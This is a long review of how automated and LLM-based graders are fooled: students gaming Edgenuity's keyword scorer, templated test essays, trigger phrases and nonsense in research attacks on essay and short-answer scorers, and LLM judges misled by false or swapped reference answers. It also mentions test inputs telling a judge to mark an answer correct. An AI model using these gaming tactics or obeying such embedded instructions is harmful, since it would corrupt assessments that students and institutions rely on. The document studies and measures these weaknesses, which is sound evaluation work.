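Six years after researchers built BABEL to prove a point, schoolchildren were exploiting a much simpler grader for actual grades. *Covid-Strapped Schools Are Using AI To Grade, So Students Are Learning* (Low, 2020) reproduces Monica Chin's report on the case for The Verge. Edgenuity sold online courses to more than 20,000 American schools, and many relied on it while their classrooms were closed during the pandemic. A 12-year-old in Los Angeles got 50 out of 100 on his first history assignment less than a second after submitting it. His mother, the historian Dana Simmons, realized that no teacher could have read it that fast. She looked at the model answers that Edgenuity displayed afterwards and guessed that the program was searching for keywords.

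From then on, her son wrote two sentences for each short-answer question and added a list of words that might be relevant. He began getting 100 on every assignment. Curmudgucation's *A Seventh Grader Kicks Edgenuity's Dumb Robograding Butt* (2020) reprints his answer to a question about how Constantinople's location made it rich. After two sentences about trade routes, the answer ends with "Profit Diversity Spain Gaul China India Africa".

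The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* quotes the rule Edgenuity had published on its website: an answer to a question graded by keywords earns 0% if it contains none of them and 100% if it contains at least one. On some other questions, according to Low, the grade depended on how many keywords the answer included.

The one-keyword rule gives credit based on keywords alone, and it also rewards listing many words. If each of the seven words at the end of the Constantinople answer independently had a one-in-five chance of being on the list, at least one would match 79% of the time. The rule also gives no credit to a correct answer that uses none of the expected words.

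Other students' methods are better evidence of wrong credit than the famous Constantinople answer, whose two ordinary sentences do answer the question. Two students at different high schools often just pasted the question into the answer box, assuming it contained some keywords. One of them did this for a whole semester and got full credit "pretty much every time". A third student submitted batches of related words only when he had no idea of the answer, and this worked more often than not. A fourth found the keywords or sample answers online and worked three into each response to avoid looking suspicious. He believed he would otherwise have failed Algebra 2.

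The effect on a course grade was limited. A developer who knew the platform estimated that short answers made up less than 5% of the course content, and many of the eight students Chin interviewed agreed that short answers were a minority of the work. Teachers could also read the answers and change the grades. Most of the students had never seen a teacher do so, although one had heard of people getting caught.

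Edgenuity didn't answer The Verge's questions. It told the radio program Here and Now that its algorithms were not meant to replace teachers' grading, but "only to provide scoring guidance to teachers", according to Curmudgucation. That may have been the intention, but the student saw a grade within a second, and that grade stood if the teacher never looked at the answer.

### Correct answers rejected in a college exam

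Wrong rejections are harder to find in the news, partly because a student who loses marks can't easily show that the grader was at fault. The best record comes from a University of Illinois programming course with about 600 students in fall 2019. *Strategies for Deploying Unreliable AI Graders in High-Transparency High-Stakes Exams*, by Azad, Chen and colleagues, describes the use of an automated short-answer grader in a midterm worth 10% of the final grade. One of the 24 exam questions asked students to explain in plain English what a piece of code does. The grader used a simple statistical model of which pairs of neighboring words occur in right and wrong answers, trained on 500 to 600 labeled responses per question.

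Students learned immediately whether the grader had accepted their answer, and could try up to three times for full credit. Afterwards they saw model answers and could appeal. Two of the researchers independently regraded all 1,140 responses without seeing the grader's decisions, and settled their disagreements with a third researcher's help. By their grading, the grader had accepted 12% of wrong responses and rejected 9% of right ones. The researchers corrected the grade of every student who had wrongly lost credit.

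The extra attempts were there to rescue students whose correct answers the grader had refused, and they did. Every student with a wrongly rejected first answer eventually got credit, 73% of them on the second try. But the students who were actually wrong also had two more chances:

| | First attempt only | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Students with a correct answer who got no credit | 6.8% | 2.3% |
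| Students with no correct answer who got credit | 14.9% | 32.9% |

This can happen without students trying to trick the grader. If a grader accepts each wrong answer with probability 0.149, independently, then 1 − 0.851³, or 38%, of students who submit three wrong answers will get credit. The observed figure is slightly lower. Three attempts let students try possible answers one at a time, and they seem to have used them that way. Students whose answers were actually wrong were more likely to change the meaning of the answer than to reword it, while those whose answers were wrongly rejected more often reworded them.

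According to the researchers' analysis, a single attempt with a more lenient cutoff would have worked better, because it could have recovered as many wrongly rejected correct answers while giving less credit to incorrect ones. If they allowed multiple attempts again, they would probably allow two and deduct 10% to 30% from credit earned on the second.

Appeals did little to correct the errors. Of the 203 students whom the grader had refused credit, 69 appealed, and four of those (5.8%) had been right. Of the 134 who didn't appeal, three (2.2%) had been right. With so few students, the difference could be due to chance. Even after seeing the model answers, students apparently couldn't tell whether the grader had made a mistake.

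Azad and colleagues think such a simple grader did well because words like "count" and "even" are good signs of a correct explanation. This is another case of keyword crediting, and it worked tolerably here. The students had practiced on similar homework questions, but there is no sign that they had worked out which phrases earned credit.

### Memorized templates, from the GRE to 2025

Lists of useful phrases for language tests have become an industry. An early sign of this appears in ETS's own data, in which e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human raters did. ETS researchers, quoted by Perelman, suggested as a possible explanation that coaching schools there might be teaching students to memorize long passages, which e-rater would score as grammatical and well structured but human raters would find somewhat off topic. This fits with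 the absence of such a gap in Taiwan, where examinees speak the same language, but differences in the grammar errors that e-rater missed could also have contributed.

The newer version of this tactic is the template, a memorized essay with gaps for the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes Pearson's attempt to detect templates in its Pearson Test of English, whose results can affect university admission, employment or immigration. One template from the web begins with "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that", followed by a gap. The rest has the connecting phrases, advanced vocabulary and varied sentences of a good essay, and would fit almost any question. This is form-only satisfaction, because the essay has these features but the test taker has shown little more than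 an ability to memorize.

People are much worse at spotting templates than at spotting BABEL's gibberish. Pearson had two raters label each of 4,000 essays as templated or not, and they agreed on 77% of them, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. A rater seeing a template for the first time tends to assume that the test taker wrote it, and becomes suspicious only when nearly identical sentences appear in other essays. A second human reader therefore protects a test less against templates than against nonsense.

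Pearson's detector compares each essay with a collection of known templates and with the text of the question, then measures how much of the essay matches neither. The researchers trained it on 213 labeled essays and tested it on 106. It flagged 32 of the 55 heavily templated essays in the test set and none of the other 51. Pearson had set the threshold high to avoid penalizing honest writers, so the detector missed 42% of the heavily templated essays. Some of those used templates that weren't in the collection.

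After Pearson released its first detector, the share of essays it flagged declined steadily. Recent essays and social media showed that test takers were switching to new templates, with influencers announcing that the "algorithm had changed". Each updated model caught more essays at first, but then its detection rate fell too. Perelman had objected that ETS's filter targeted one particular text generator. Pearson's experience suggests that the problem is more general, since a filter built from known tricks starts to lose effectiveness as soon as people learn that it exists.

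Encouragingly, online advice increasingly told test takers to write about the actual question, put more than one word in each gap and avoid errors in the text they add. If they follow this advice, the easiest way to get a high score is now somewhat closer to writing English. Pearson doesn't report whether test takers' English improved.

### How common gaming is, and whether another grader would do better

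These cases show that people find and exploit flaws in graders, sometimes within days, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Eight interviews are too few to estimate a rate across Edgenuity's 20,000 schools, especially since students who had a trick had a more interesting story to tell. Pearson removed the percentages from its chart of detection rates. Raters in its labeling exercise called about 71% of the essays templated, but we can't take this as the share among all test takers without knowing how Pearson chose the essays. ETS's filter flagged very few real essays, which shows only that few examinees write like BABEL.

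Student complaints are not a reliable way to find grading errors. In the Illinois exam, students' trust in the grader had no detectable relation to whether it had misgraded them, and a student with undeserved full marks has no reason to appeal. Official checks can miss the problem too. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) reports that machine scoring of the state's tests, with doubtful responses sent to people, met all performance criteria on a random sample. Like other samples of ordinary answers, this one probably contained few manipulated responses.

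There is even less evidence on whether a different grader would have been fooled by the same answers. The closest evidence comes from the e-rater challenge and the Illinois exam, where people regraded the same answers. Nobody published results from having a teacher or another program regrade the pasted questions that earned full marks on Edgenuity. The BABEL essays went to several programs, but all were essay scorers of the same generation. An LLM judge would probably reject a pasted question, with or without a rubric. It is much less clear whether it would also detect a good template, given how often Pearson's human raters disagreed.

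## Experiments with doctored essays and short answers

The 27 writers who tried to fool e-rater in 2001 could change anything they liked, so it is hard to tell which of their tricks affected the scores. Later researchers mostly used a more controlled method. They took real students' responses, made the same alteration to each one, scored both versions with the same grader and measured how much the scores changed. The alteration must have caused any difference, apart from random variation in graders that don't always give the same response the same score.

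How a good grader should respond depends on the alteration. For an answer about ice, pasting a second copy below the first shouldn't raise the score, shuffling the words should lower it sharply, and replacing "water" with "H2O" shouldn't change it. Some researchers generate nonsense responses instead of altering real ones. Nonsense should get no credit, so they only have to count how many of these responses get any.

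### Putting a number on susceptibility

In *Managing What We Can Measure*, Higgins and Heilman (2014) applied this method to scorers from a public competition, the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP). They repeated answers and added general academic words and words related to the question. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) report in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer* that the scorers were vulnerable.

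A related ETS patent gives the formula. Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines to Gaming*, define the "score lift" of an alteration $s$ over $N$ responses $R_1, \dots, R_N$ as

$$\text{lift} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\text{Score}(s(R_i)) - \text{Score}(R_i)\big].$$

The patent's example covers three scoring engines and ten questions. The program repeated each response up to two extra times, added up to 30 words from the question and added up to 30 academic words, in every combination, which gave 53 altered versions of each response. The patent reports which combination raised scores the most for each question and engine.

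Two extra copies of the response raised one engine's scores by only 0.18 points on average, but the best combination raised them by more than a full point on four of the ten questions. The ten questions are probably those of the ASAP short-answer competition. If so, all four used a scale from 0 to 2, and the gain was more than half the scale. A student in an exam would gain somewhat less, because they would have to pick a combination without seeing the scores. All three engines gave some extra credit for random words from the question.

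### Essay scorers that were both too stable and too sensitive

By 2020 the leading essay scorers in research were neural networks. Unlike e-rater, which uses a fixed list of features, they learn to predict human scores from the text itself. They have no written criteria, so anything that happens to separate good essays from bad ones in the training data can affect the score.

Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, tested four such networks and an older feature-based scorer called EASE on 2,600 responses by high school students. They changed up to a quarter of each response. Some changes added song lyrics, political speeches or false statements, while others deleted sentences, broke the grammar or shuffled the order. EASE scored about 82% of the altered responses higher than the originals, while the most robust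 network did so for only about 7%.

The average lift can hide large changes in scores. A third scorer is a network that compares each essay with stored samples for every grade. In one set of tests, it raised the scores of about half the altered essays by 23.5% of the scale and lowered the rest by about as much, so the average lift would be close to zero.

People were more consistent. Kabra and colleagues surveyed 200 people, and 92% gave an essay a lower mark when it had song lyrics added, 80% when it had false statements added and 72% when it had sentences repeated. The participants saw both versions, so they could spot the changes more easily than a teacher who reads only the altered one.

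Nonsense from the BABEL generator also scored well. A network built on BERT, an early language model from Google, gave it 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 6 for one question and 53 out of 60 for another. The most robust network gave it 2.5 and 33.9, which is still far too high.

In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) found that all three networks they tested were overstable, meaning that large changes to an essay barely move its score, and oversensitive, meaning that a tiny change moves it a lot. They looked for the cause with a method that divides an essay's score among its words.

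The networks were highly overstable. Deleting the 40% of words that contributed least to the score changed it by less than 1% with one network. The researchers also cut an essay down to the 40% of words that contributed most and shuffled them. Its score out of 30 went from 25 to 26 with one network, from 16 to 15 with another and from 4 to 5 with the third. Word order had very little effect, so on the ice question such a scorer could hardly distinguish the close answer from the reversed one, which uses nearly the same words.

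To demonstrate oversensitivity, Singla and colleagues searched for trigger phrases, short strings of words that change the score of almost any essay. The search starts from a phrase like "the the the" and repeatedly swaps in words that, based on the network's internal calculations, should move the score in the desired direction. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised one network's score for every essay on one question, by half the scale on average. On another question, "grandkids auditory auditory" lowered 97% of the scores. Across five questions, three-word triggers raised between 43% and 100% of that network's scores, and between 46% and 89% of the BERT-based network's scores, depending on the question.

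Finding a trigger requires access to the network, but any student can memorize it afterwards. Two experienced raters said essays with triggers should lose a little credit. They agreed that the score should drop for most of the overstability tests, often because they could no longer understand the text.

Both faults follow from scoring by individual words. An essay's score holds as long as the words that go with good grades stay in it, and jumps if a strong one is added. This is essentially keyword crediting, except that the network learned the keywords rather than using a list someone wrote. The keywords also differ between scorers. Perelman had found that e-rater rewards obscure vocabulary, but in Singla and colleagues' tests words like "legerdemain" and "propinquity" lowered the score, while "celebration" and "demonstration" raised it.

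Newer networks fixed part of the problem. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on about 15,500 school essays and tested it on about 10,400 others. Shuffling the words lowered the average score by 2.10 points on a scale of 1 to 6. Appending ten words typical of good essays lowered it by 0.09, and adding a pompous paragraph that would fit any topic lowered it by 0.05.

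Adding a second copy of the essay raised the score by 0.93 points on average, and adding a third brought the total gain to 1.28. Nearly 80% of the essays gained at least a point from a single repetition. This is probably because good student essays tend to be longer than bad ones, so a network can predict human scores quite well from length. On unaltered essays, DeBERTa agreed closely with human raters, at 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

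### Nonsense and trigger words in short answers

Short-answer graders are supposed to judge content and tolerate bad spelling, but this tolerance turned out to be a weakness. Ding and colleagues generated 25,000 wrong answers to the ten ASAP short-answer questions, using 25 methods that ranged from generating random letters to shuffling the words of a correct answer. They scored these answers with a conventional classifier based on fragments of words and phrases, and with a neural network.

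The classifier gave zero to about 77% of the wrong answers, while the network did so for only 53%. But the network agreed better with human graders on real answers (0.77 against the classifier's 0.67), so a school choosing by that agreement would have picked the grader that more often gave credit to wrong answers.

On a chemistry question, the classifier accepted more than 90% of the answers made of random letters, including "nswvtnvakgxpm", which got full marks. Word fragments help the classifier recognize "bambboo" as a misspelling of "bamboo", but they also earn credit when the full word is absent. The random answer contains "ns", which occurs in "constant", a word that often appears in correct answers, and "kg", the abbreviation for kilogram.

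Both scorers wrongly accepted answers built from vocabulary related to the question more often than answers built from general English. One scorer accepted up to 60% of the shuffled answers as at least partly correct. Removing word fragments from the classifier and training it on nonsense made it considerably more robust, but often less accurate on real answers.

Researchers also found trigger words for short-answer graders. Filighera, Steuer and Rensing, in *Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems*, looked for short sequences that would get wrong answers past a leading grader of the time, using the same kind of search that Singla and colleagues later used on essays. These sequences can look odd to a human reader, so in *Cheating Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2022), a team that again included Filighera and Steuer used only adjectives and adverbs, in places where they are grammatical.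 The attacker submits answers before the exam to learn which of these words the grader associates with correct answers, then adds them to a wrong one. This worked on graders built from BERT and from T5, another Google model. Willms and Padó (2022), in *A Transformer for SAG*, could also deceive a grader of the same type by repeating an answer once or twice.

### A medical exam and its defenses

The studies so far have mostly used graders built for research. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested ACTA, a system developed for medical exams. Most of the researchers work at the National Board of Medical Examiners, an American testing organization. Their data consisted of 36,735 answers to 71 questions from an end-of-semester exam used by medical schools in the US and Canada.

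Each question describes a patient and asks for an answer such as the most likely diagnosis. In one, a 26-year-old man has tingling fingers and increasingly weak legs two weeks after a respiratory infection, and the correct answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome. ACTA finds the most similar answer that people have already graded and copies its grade if the two answers are similar enough. It is therefore a reference-guided grader with hundreds of reference answers per question, some of them wrong. It grades real answers almost as well as people do.

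The researchers imitated three things a student might try without knowing the answer:

- **Words from the case.** The student copies words from the description of the patient, in order or at random.
- **A summary of the case.** The student restates the description, for which the researchers used ChatGPT.
- **A mixed answer.** The student gives a correct diagnosis together with a plausible wrong one. The exam's guidelines count this as incorrect.

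ACTA accepted 6.1% of the copied words, 18.9% of the summaries and 43.5% of the mixed answers. An earlier study at the same organization had found a higher rate, 57%, for lists with one correct answer. Mixed answers do so well because of how ACTA compares answers. "Guillain-Barré syndrome, myasthenia gravis" resembles the correct answer, "Guillain-Barré syndrome", more than it resembles most wrong answers, so ACTA is likely to give it the same grade as the correct answer, an error caused by reference anchoring.

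The risk probably depends on the question. The researchers plotted the answers to two questions, placing similar answers close together. The doctored answers overlapped heavily with correct ones on one question and stood apart on the other. The plot reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, so answers that overlap in it may still be separable. But it suggests that copying could succeed much more often on a few questions than the overall rate of 6%. Three of the doctored answers matched real correct answers exactly, because the case description happened to contain the right words.

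The researchers then tried several defenses. For adversarial training, they added doctored answers, labeled as incorrect, to ACTA's collection. They also combined ACTA with four language models trained on medical or scientific text, either by majority vote or by ridge regression, which learns how much weight to give each model. Finally, they had GPT-4 grade 100 answers of each kind. The table shows the share of doctored answers that each version wrongly accepted.

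| Grader | Words from the case | Summary | Mixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTA, original | 6.1% | 18.9% | 43.5% |
| ACTA, trained on all three tactics | 1.7% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| ACTA, trained only on the other two | 6.7% | 4.0% | 6.7% |
| Five models by ridge regression, trained on all three | 1.4% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| Five models by ridge regression, trained only on the other two | 4.0% | 2.9% | 6.8% |
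| GPT-4 | 11% | 3% | 1% |

Adversarial training worked very well against tactics included in ACTA's training data, and it did not noticeably hurt performance on real answers. But this is the easy case, because the same procedure generated the doctored answers for both training and testing, and real students would be less predictable.

The third row better indicates how ACTA would handle a new tactic, and the results are mixed. Training on copied words and summaries cut the acceptance of mixed answers from 43.5% to 6.7%, but training on summaries and mixed answers did not reduce the acceptance of copied words. ACTA may have improved on mixed answers by becoming less likely to accept unusually long answers. If so, it might also reject a correct answer from a student who writes a lot, although the results on real answers show no sign of this.

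Combining models added little. With training on all three tactics, ridge regression lowered the acceptance of mixed answers from 4.1% to 3.5%, a difference of about one answer among the roughly 175 in the test set. Majority voting gave much the same rates with that training and did slightly worse on unfamiliar tactics. The only clear gain was on copied words when ACTA hadn't been trained on that tactic.

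GPT-4 almost never accepted a mixed answer, and Khatore and colleagues also found that LLM judges mostly resisted mixed lists written by language models. But GPT-4 accepted 11 of 100 answers made of copied words. With so few answers, the true rate could be from about 6% to 19%, so GPT-4 may be no worse than the original ACTA on these answers. It graded 93% of real answers correctly, a lower rate than ACTA's.

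The GPT-4 figures come from a prompt with only the question and the response, so GPT-4 was a holistic grader in this test. The researchers also tried two prompts that included sample correct answers, and report that the holistic prompt did best overall. They don't give figures for the other two, so the size of the advantage is unknown. A newer judge might make better use of the samples.

GPT-4's written explanations show how copied words can earn credit from a grader with no reference. In some cases GPT-4 worked out the diagnosis from the question and then treated the response as if it had given that diagnosis. In another case the correct answer was hemolysis (the destruction of red blood cells) due to an inherited enzyme deficiency. The response said only that a man on anti-malaria drugs showed signs of hemolysis, and GPT-4 accepted it even though it didn't mention the deficiency.

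### Language-model scorers in 2026

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, repeated many of the old tests on a scorer built with GPT-5 models. The exam it scores describes workplace and study situations, such as two friends disagreeing about how to run a group project, and asks students what should be done. LLM judges check each response for behavior that shows the skill in question, such as collaboration, and a regression model turns their findings into a score from 1 to 5. The scorer is close to a rubric-guided grader whose weights come from human scores.

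The researchers altered 545 real responses, chosen to cover the whole range of scores:

| Alteration | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Second copy of the response | 2.82 |
| Sentence naming the skill that the question tests | 3.09 |
| Sentence restating the situation | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |
| Random changes to 30% of the characters | 2.98 |
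| Response moved to another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Response moved to a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

Repetition had raised DeBERTa's scores by almost a point a few months earlier, but now it lowered them slightly. Naming the skill, "collaboration", did not raise scores either. Rewriting the responses in simpler or more complex English made little difference. This scorer's grades evidently depend on something closer to content than its predecessors' did.

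Off-topic responses, made by moving a response to another question on the same skill, kept about 65% of the points they had earned above the minimum, and only 13% got the lowest score. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because general remarks about listening to everyone and agreeing on a plan suit almost any question about teamwork. That would also explain why the stock sentence gained 0.17 points. The gain is small, but a student could memorize several such sentences, and Walsh and Ivan tested only one. Both researchers work for the company that runs the exam, and no human raters rescored the altered responses.

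In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) tested how an older open model, Qwen 2.5-72B, grades answers to school science questions. The title is slightly misleading by this report's definitions, because the judge's prompt contains a reference answer and a list of possible verdicts, such as "correct", "contradictory" and "irrelevant", but no criteria specific to each question. When they replaced the students' answers with empty phrases, instructions to grade the answer as correct, or fake grading output, the judge gave no credit in more than 90% of cases.

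The one-word answer "solution" earned full credit 4.6% of the time and partial credit another 5%. In one case, the judge wrote that the student had correctly said two solutions would have the same mass because they had the same concentration. The student's answer contained none of this, so the judge had apparently taken the explanation from the reference and credited it to the student. GPT-4 made a similar mistake without a reference when it supplied the diagnosis itself, so removing the reference doesn't prevent the error.

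Deng and colleagues also made small changes to real answers. Paraphrasing hardly affected the judge's accuracy, but automatically replacing words with synonyms lowered it more than any other change. Some of this drop reflects damage to the answers and not a fault in the judge, so it is weaker evidence of reference anchoring than it appears. In one of the study's two examples, the program turned "The motor will go on" into "The alarm will go off", which is wrong. In the other, it turned a clear sentence about topaz into barely readable English, though the judge's stated reason, that the student had named quartz, was false. The paraphrasing result is better evidence, and it suggests that this judge tolerated rewording fairly well.

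Style still affects some judges' scores. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), informal language lowered essay scores by an average of 1.9 points out of 10 with a Llama model and 1.2 with a Qwen model. Grammar errors lowered them by 0.6 and 0.3, respectively. On mathematics and programming tasks, only one of the style changes had a statistically significant effect. Many teachers would also penalize informal language in an essay, so the penalty isn't necessarily an error, but it is one if the grade is supposed to measure only the argument.

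The crudest weaknesses are mostly gone from the systems that researchers tested in 2026. Repeating an answer no longer raises its score, and an empty answer rarely earns credit. This may be due as much to how the scorers work as to stronger models. DeBERTa learned to reproduce human scores from whole essays, in which length was a useful clue, whereas Walsh and Ivan's judges check for particular behavior and a formula then converts their findings into a score. The length problem might well return if a school trained a modern language model directly on past grades.

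Graders still give credit for relevant material that doesn't answer the question, whether it is words from a patient's case, a stock sentence or a good response to a different question. Triggers are also an open problem. Singla and colleagues found theirs by searching for whatever a particular scorer rewarded, while the 2026 studies tried fixed alterations, many of them designed to fool older programs. Deng and colleagues list a search like Singla's as future work.

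## Experiments with wrong, swapped and incomplete reference answers

The experiments with doctored answers changed only the response, but other researchers have kept the response and changed the reference. On the ice question, for example, a teacher could change the reference to "Ice floats because it is denser than liquid water" and see whether the close answer still gets full marks.

When the reference conflicts with the physics, it isn't obvious whether a judge should fail the close answer, as the reference requires, or pass it, as the physics requires. Some researchers have scored failing it as correct and others have scored passing it as correct, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their results.

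### A false solution in physics

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five judges mark answers to 1,151 questions from British school exams and university textbooks. GPT-3.5, not students, wrote the answers, which were usefully varied in quality. Three human markers set the standard, usually by majority, and gave 57% of the answers full marks.

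Each judge marked every answer with no reference solution, with the correct one and with a false one. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 create the false solutions by altering the correct ones, for example by changing the result by a factor of ten, flipping its sign or picking another multiple-choice option. In a solution about freezing water, a factor-of-ten change might turn an expansion of 9% into 90%.

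The table shows the average marking error as a share of the available marks. A single human marker was off by 5.1% on average.

| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 36.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2% | 10.1% | 38.4% |

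Every judge did better with no solution than with a false one. The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because their prompts differed only in the solution. Every judge's error at least tripled between those columns.

The harm from false reference solutions is clearest on the 652 answers that deserved full marks, where any error is a wrongly lost mark. The judges took away roughly 4% to 12% of the marks on these answers when they had the correct solution or none, and 29% to 60% when they had a false one. On five questions worth several marks each, all five judges gave zero to a fully correct answer. Near-total rejection was probably more common than that, since the errors in the five judges' average marks had a second peak at 80% to 100% of the available marks.

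Still, the judges only partly followed the false solutions. Correct answers kept at least 40% of their marks on average, and good answers tended to score higher than bad ones. The rank correlation between Claude's marks and the human marks fell from 0.89 with the correct solution to 0.72 with the false one, and GPT-5.2's fell from 0.86 to 0.64.

### A different answer as the reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, instead used about 3,450 short factual questions from four datasets: NQ-Open and PopQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time). They gave each question a second, false reference and prepared two responses, one matching each reference. Thirteen judges then graded the responses with the SimpleQA prompt.

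One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, and the swapped one is Bing Russell, a name that the researchers drew at random from the answers to other questions. Two references and two responses make four pairings. A judge could handle them by any of four simple rules:

| Reference and response | Follow the reference | Use own knowledge | Require both | Accept either |
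|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan, Shere Khan | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Shere Khan, Bing Russell | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Bing Russell, Shere Khan | reject | accept | reject | accept |
| Bing Russell, Bing Russell | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| Accuracy with swapped reference | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The researchers treat "follow the reference" as the answer key. They define a judge's accuracy with one kind of reference as

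$$\text{ACC}^{a} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{b \in \{o,s\}} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{\,a,b} = y_i^{\,a,b}\big]$$

where $a$ is the reference (original $o$ or swapped $s$), $b$ is the response that matches one or the other, $\hat{y}$ is the judge's verdict and $y$ is the answer key's. Their main measure is the accuracy gap, $\text{ACC}^{o} - \text{ACC}^{s}$. A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero.

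All four rules grade perfectly when the reference is correct, so a developer who validates a judge only with correct references can't tell whether the judge uses them.

On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the level of guessing, but its verdicts were quite consistent. It rejected 85.5% of the true answers, in line with the swapped reference, and 86% of the answers that matched the swapped reference. In effect, it mostly required an answer to be both true and in the reference. Qwen-3-4B in its "thinking" version, a small reasoning model, came closer to accepting any answer that was either true or in the reference. It passed 92.7% of the answers that matched the swapped reference and 76% of the true ones. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted 77% of the true answers despite the reference, and its accuracy by the researchers' key was 35.1%, worse than chance.

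The cause seems to be a conflict between the swapped reference and the judge's prior knowledge. When the swapped reference was the judge's own mistaken answer, the gap almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the instructions. The gap was larger when the swapped-in name belonged to a famous person rather than an obscure one, and for facts that never change rather than facts that change often. Absurd references also did more harm than believable ones. When GPT-5 supplied a plausible wrong answer instead of a random one, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ shrank from 48.7 points to 22.0. One such plausible answer was "glaciers" for what Iceland is made of, where the correct answer was "volcanoes".

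### Whether more capable judges still fail

Lee and colleagues conclude that the failure doesn't go away as judges become more capable, and describe substantial drops in accuracy for all of them. Their own results support a narrower claim. These are the accuracy gaps, in percentage points, for random swaps:

| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 |
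| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The researchers concluded that size alone didn't help the models that answer directly. For example, the 30B version of Qwen-3 has a larger gap than the 4B version on every dataset, and on SciQ the gap for Qwen-2.5 grows from 42.3 points at 7B to 57.6 at 72B.

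But size is only one measure of capability. At 30B, the gap is more than two thirds smaller for the thinking version on all four datasets, and the larger thinking version is clearly better than the smaller one. GPT-5 has almost no gap. Its accuracy on SciQ fell from 97.6% to 95.3%, and its largest drop across the four random-swap and four plausible-swap tests was 2.8 points. The table is evidence that ignoring the reference was mainly a weakness of models that don't reason before they answer. The GPT-5 version tested dates from August 2025, and I would be surprised if newer reasoning models did much worse.

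### Why judges seem both to follow and to ignore a wrong reference

Different scoring rules explain much of why the physics judges deferred to a false solution while GPT-4o appeared to ignore a false answer. When a judge rejects a correct answer because the reference disagrees, the physics study counts an error, but Lee and colleagues count a success. Across their eight tests, when the reference was false, GPT-4o rejected 85.5% to 99.5% of the true answers and GPT-5 rejected 91.8% to 99.3%. Both judges therefore strongly showed the behavior that Yeadon and colleagues warn about.

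GPT-4o's bad results came from the other pairing, in which the response repeats the false reference. The physics study did not test this pairing, because nobody wrote answers to match the false solutions. A judge that requires an answer to be both true and in the reference would behave the same way in both studies and fail both.

Scoring verdicts against the facts instead of the swapped reference can reverse the ranking of judges. If the original answers are all true and the swapped ones all false, the two standards disagree on every verdict, so accuracy by the facts is $1 - \text{ACC}^{s}$. By that measure, GPT-5 scores 4.7% on SciQ with random swaps, while Qwen-2.5-72B, one of the worst judges when scored against the swapped reference, scores 64.9%.

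The tasks also differ in how easily a judge could notice the problem. Anyone who has heard of Mowgli can see that the answer "Bing Russell" is wrong. A physics result that is off by a factor of ten looks normal without doing the calculation, and the judges in the main physics experiment had to give a mark without writing out any working.

In two studies, telling the judge to work through the question first could shift it towards its own knowledge, which improved marking in physics but counted as a failure in the swap test. When Yeadon and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step before marking physics answers, its error with false solutions fell from 36.9% to 25.3%. In the swap test, a similar instruction made GPT-4o less likely to follow random swapped references on three of the four datasets, and raised its gap on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases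 in which this instruction had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and found that GPT-4o had openly overruled the reference in all of them.

Models trained to reason seem to be misled more by wrong references. GPT-5 and the thinking versions of Qwen followed swapped references more closely, and DeepSeek's reasoning model had an error of 39.1% with false physics solutions, slightly worse than the ordinary model. This pattern is tentative, because the DeepSeek difference is small and step-by-step instructions reduced GPT-4o's gap when the swaps were plausible.

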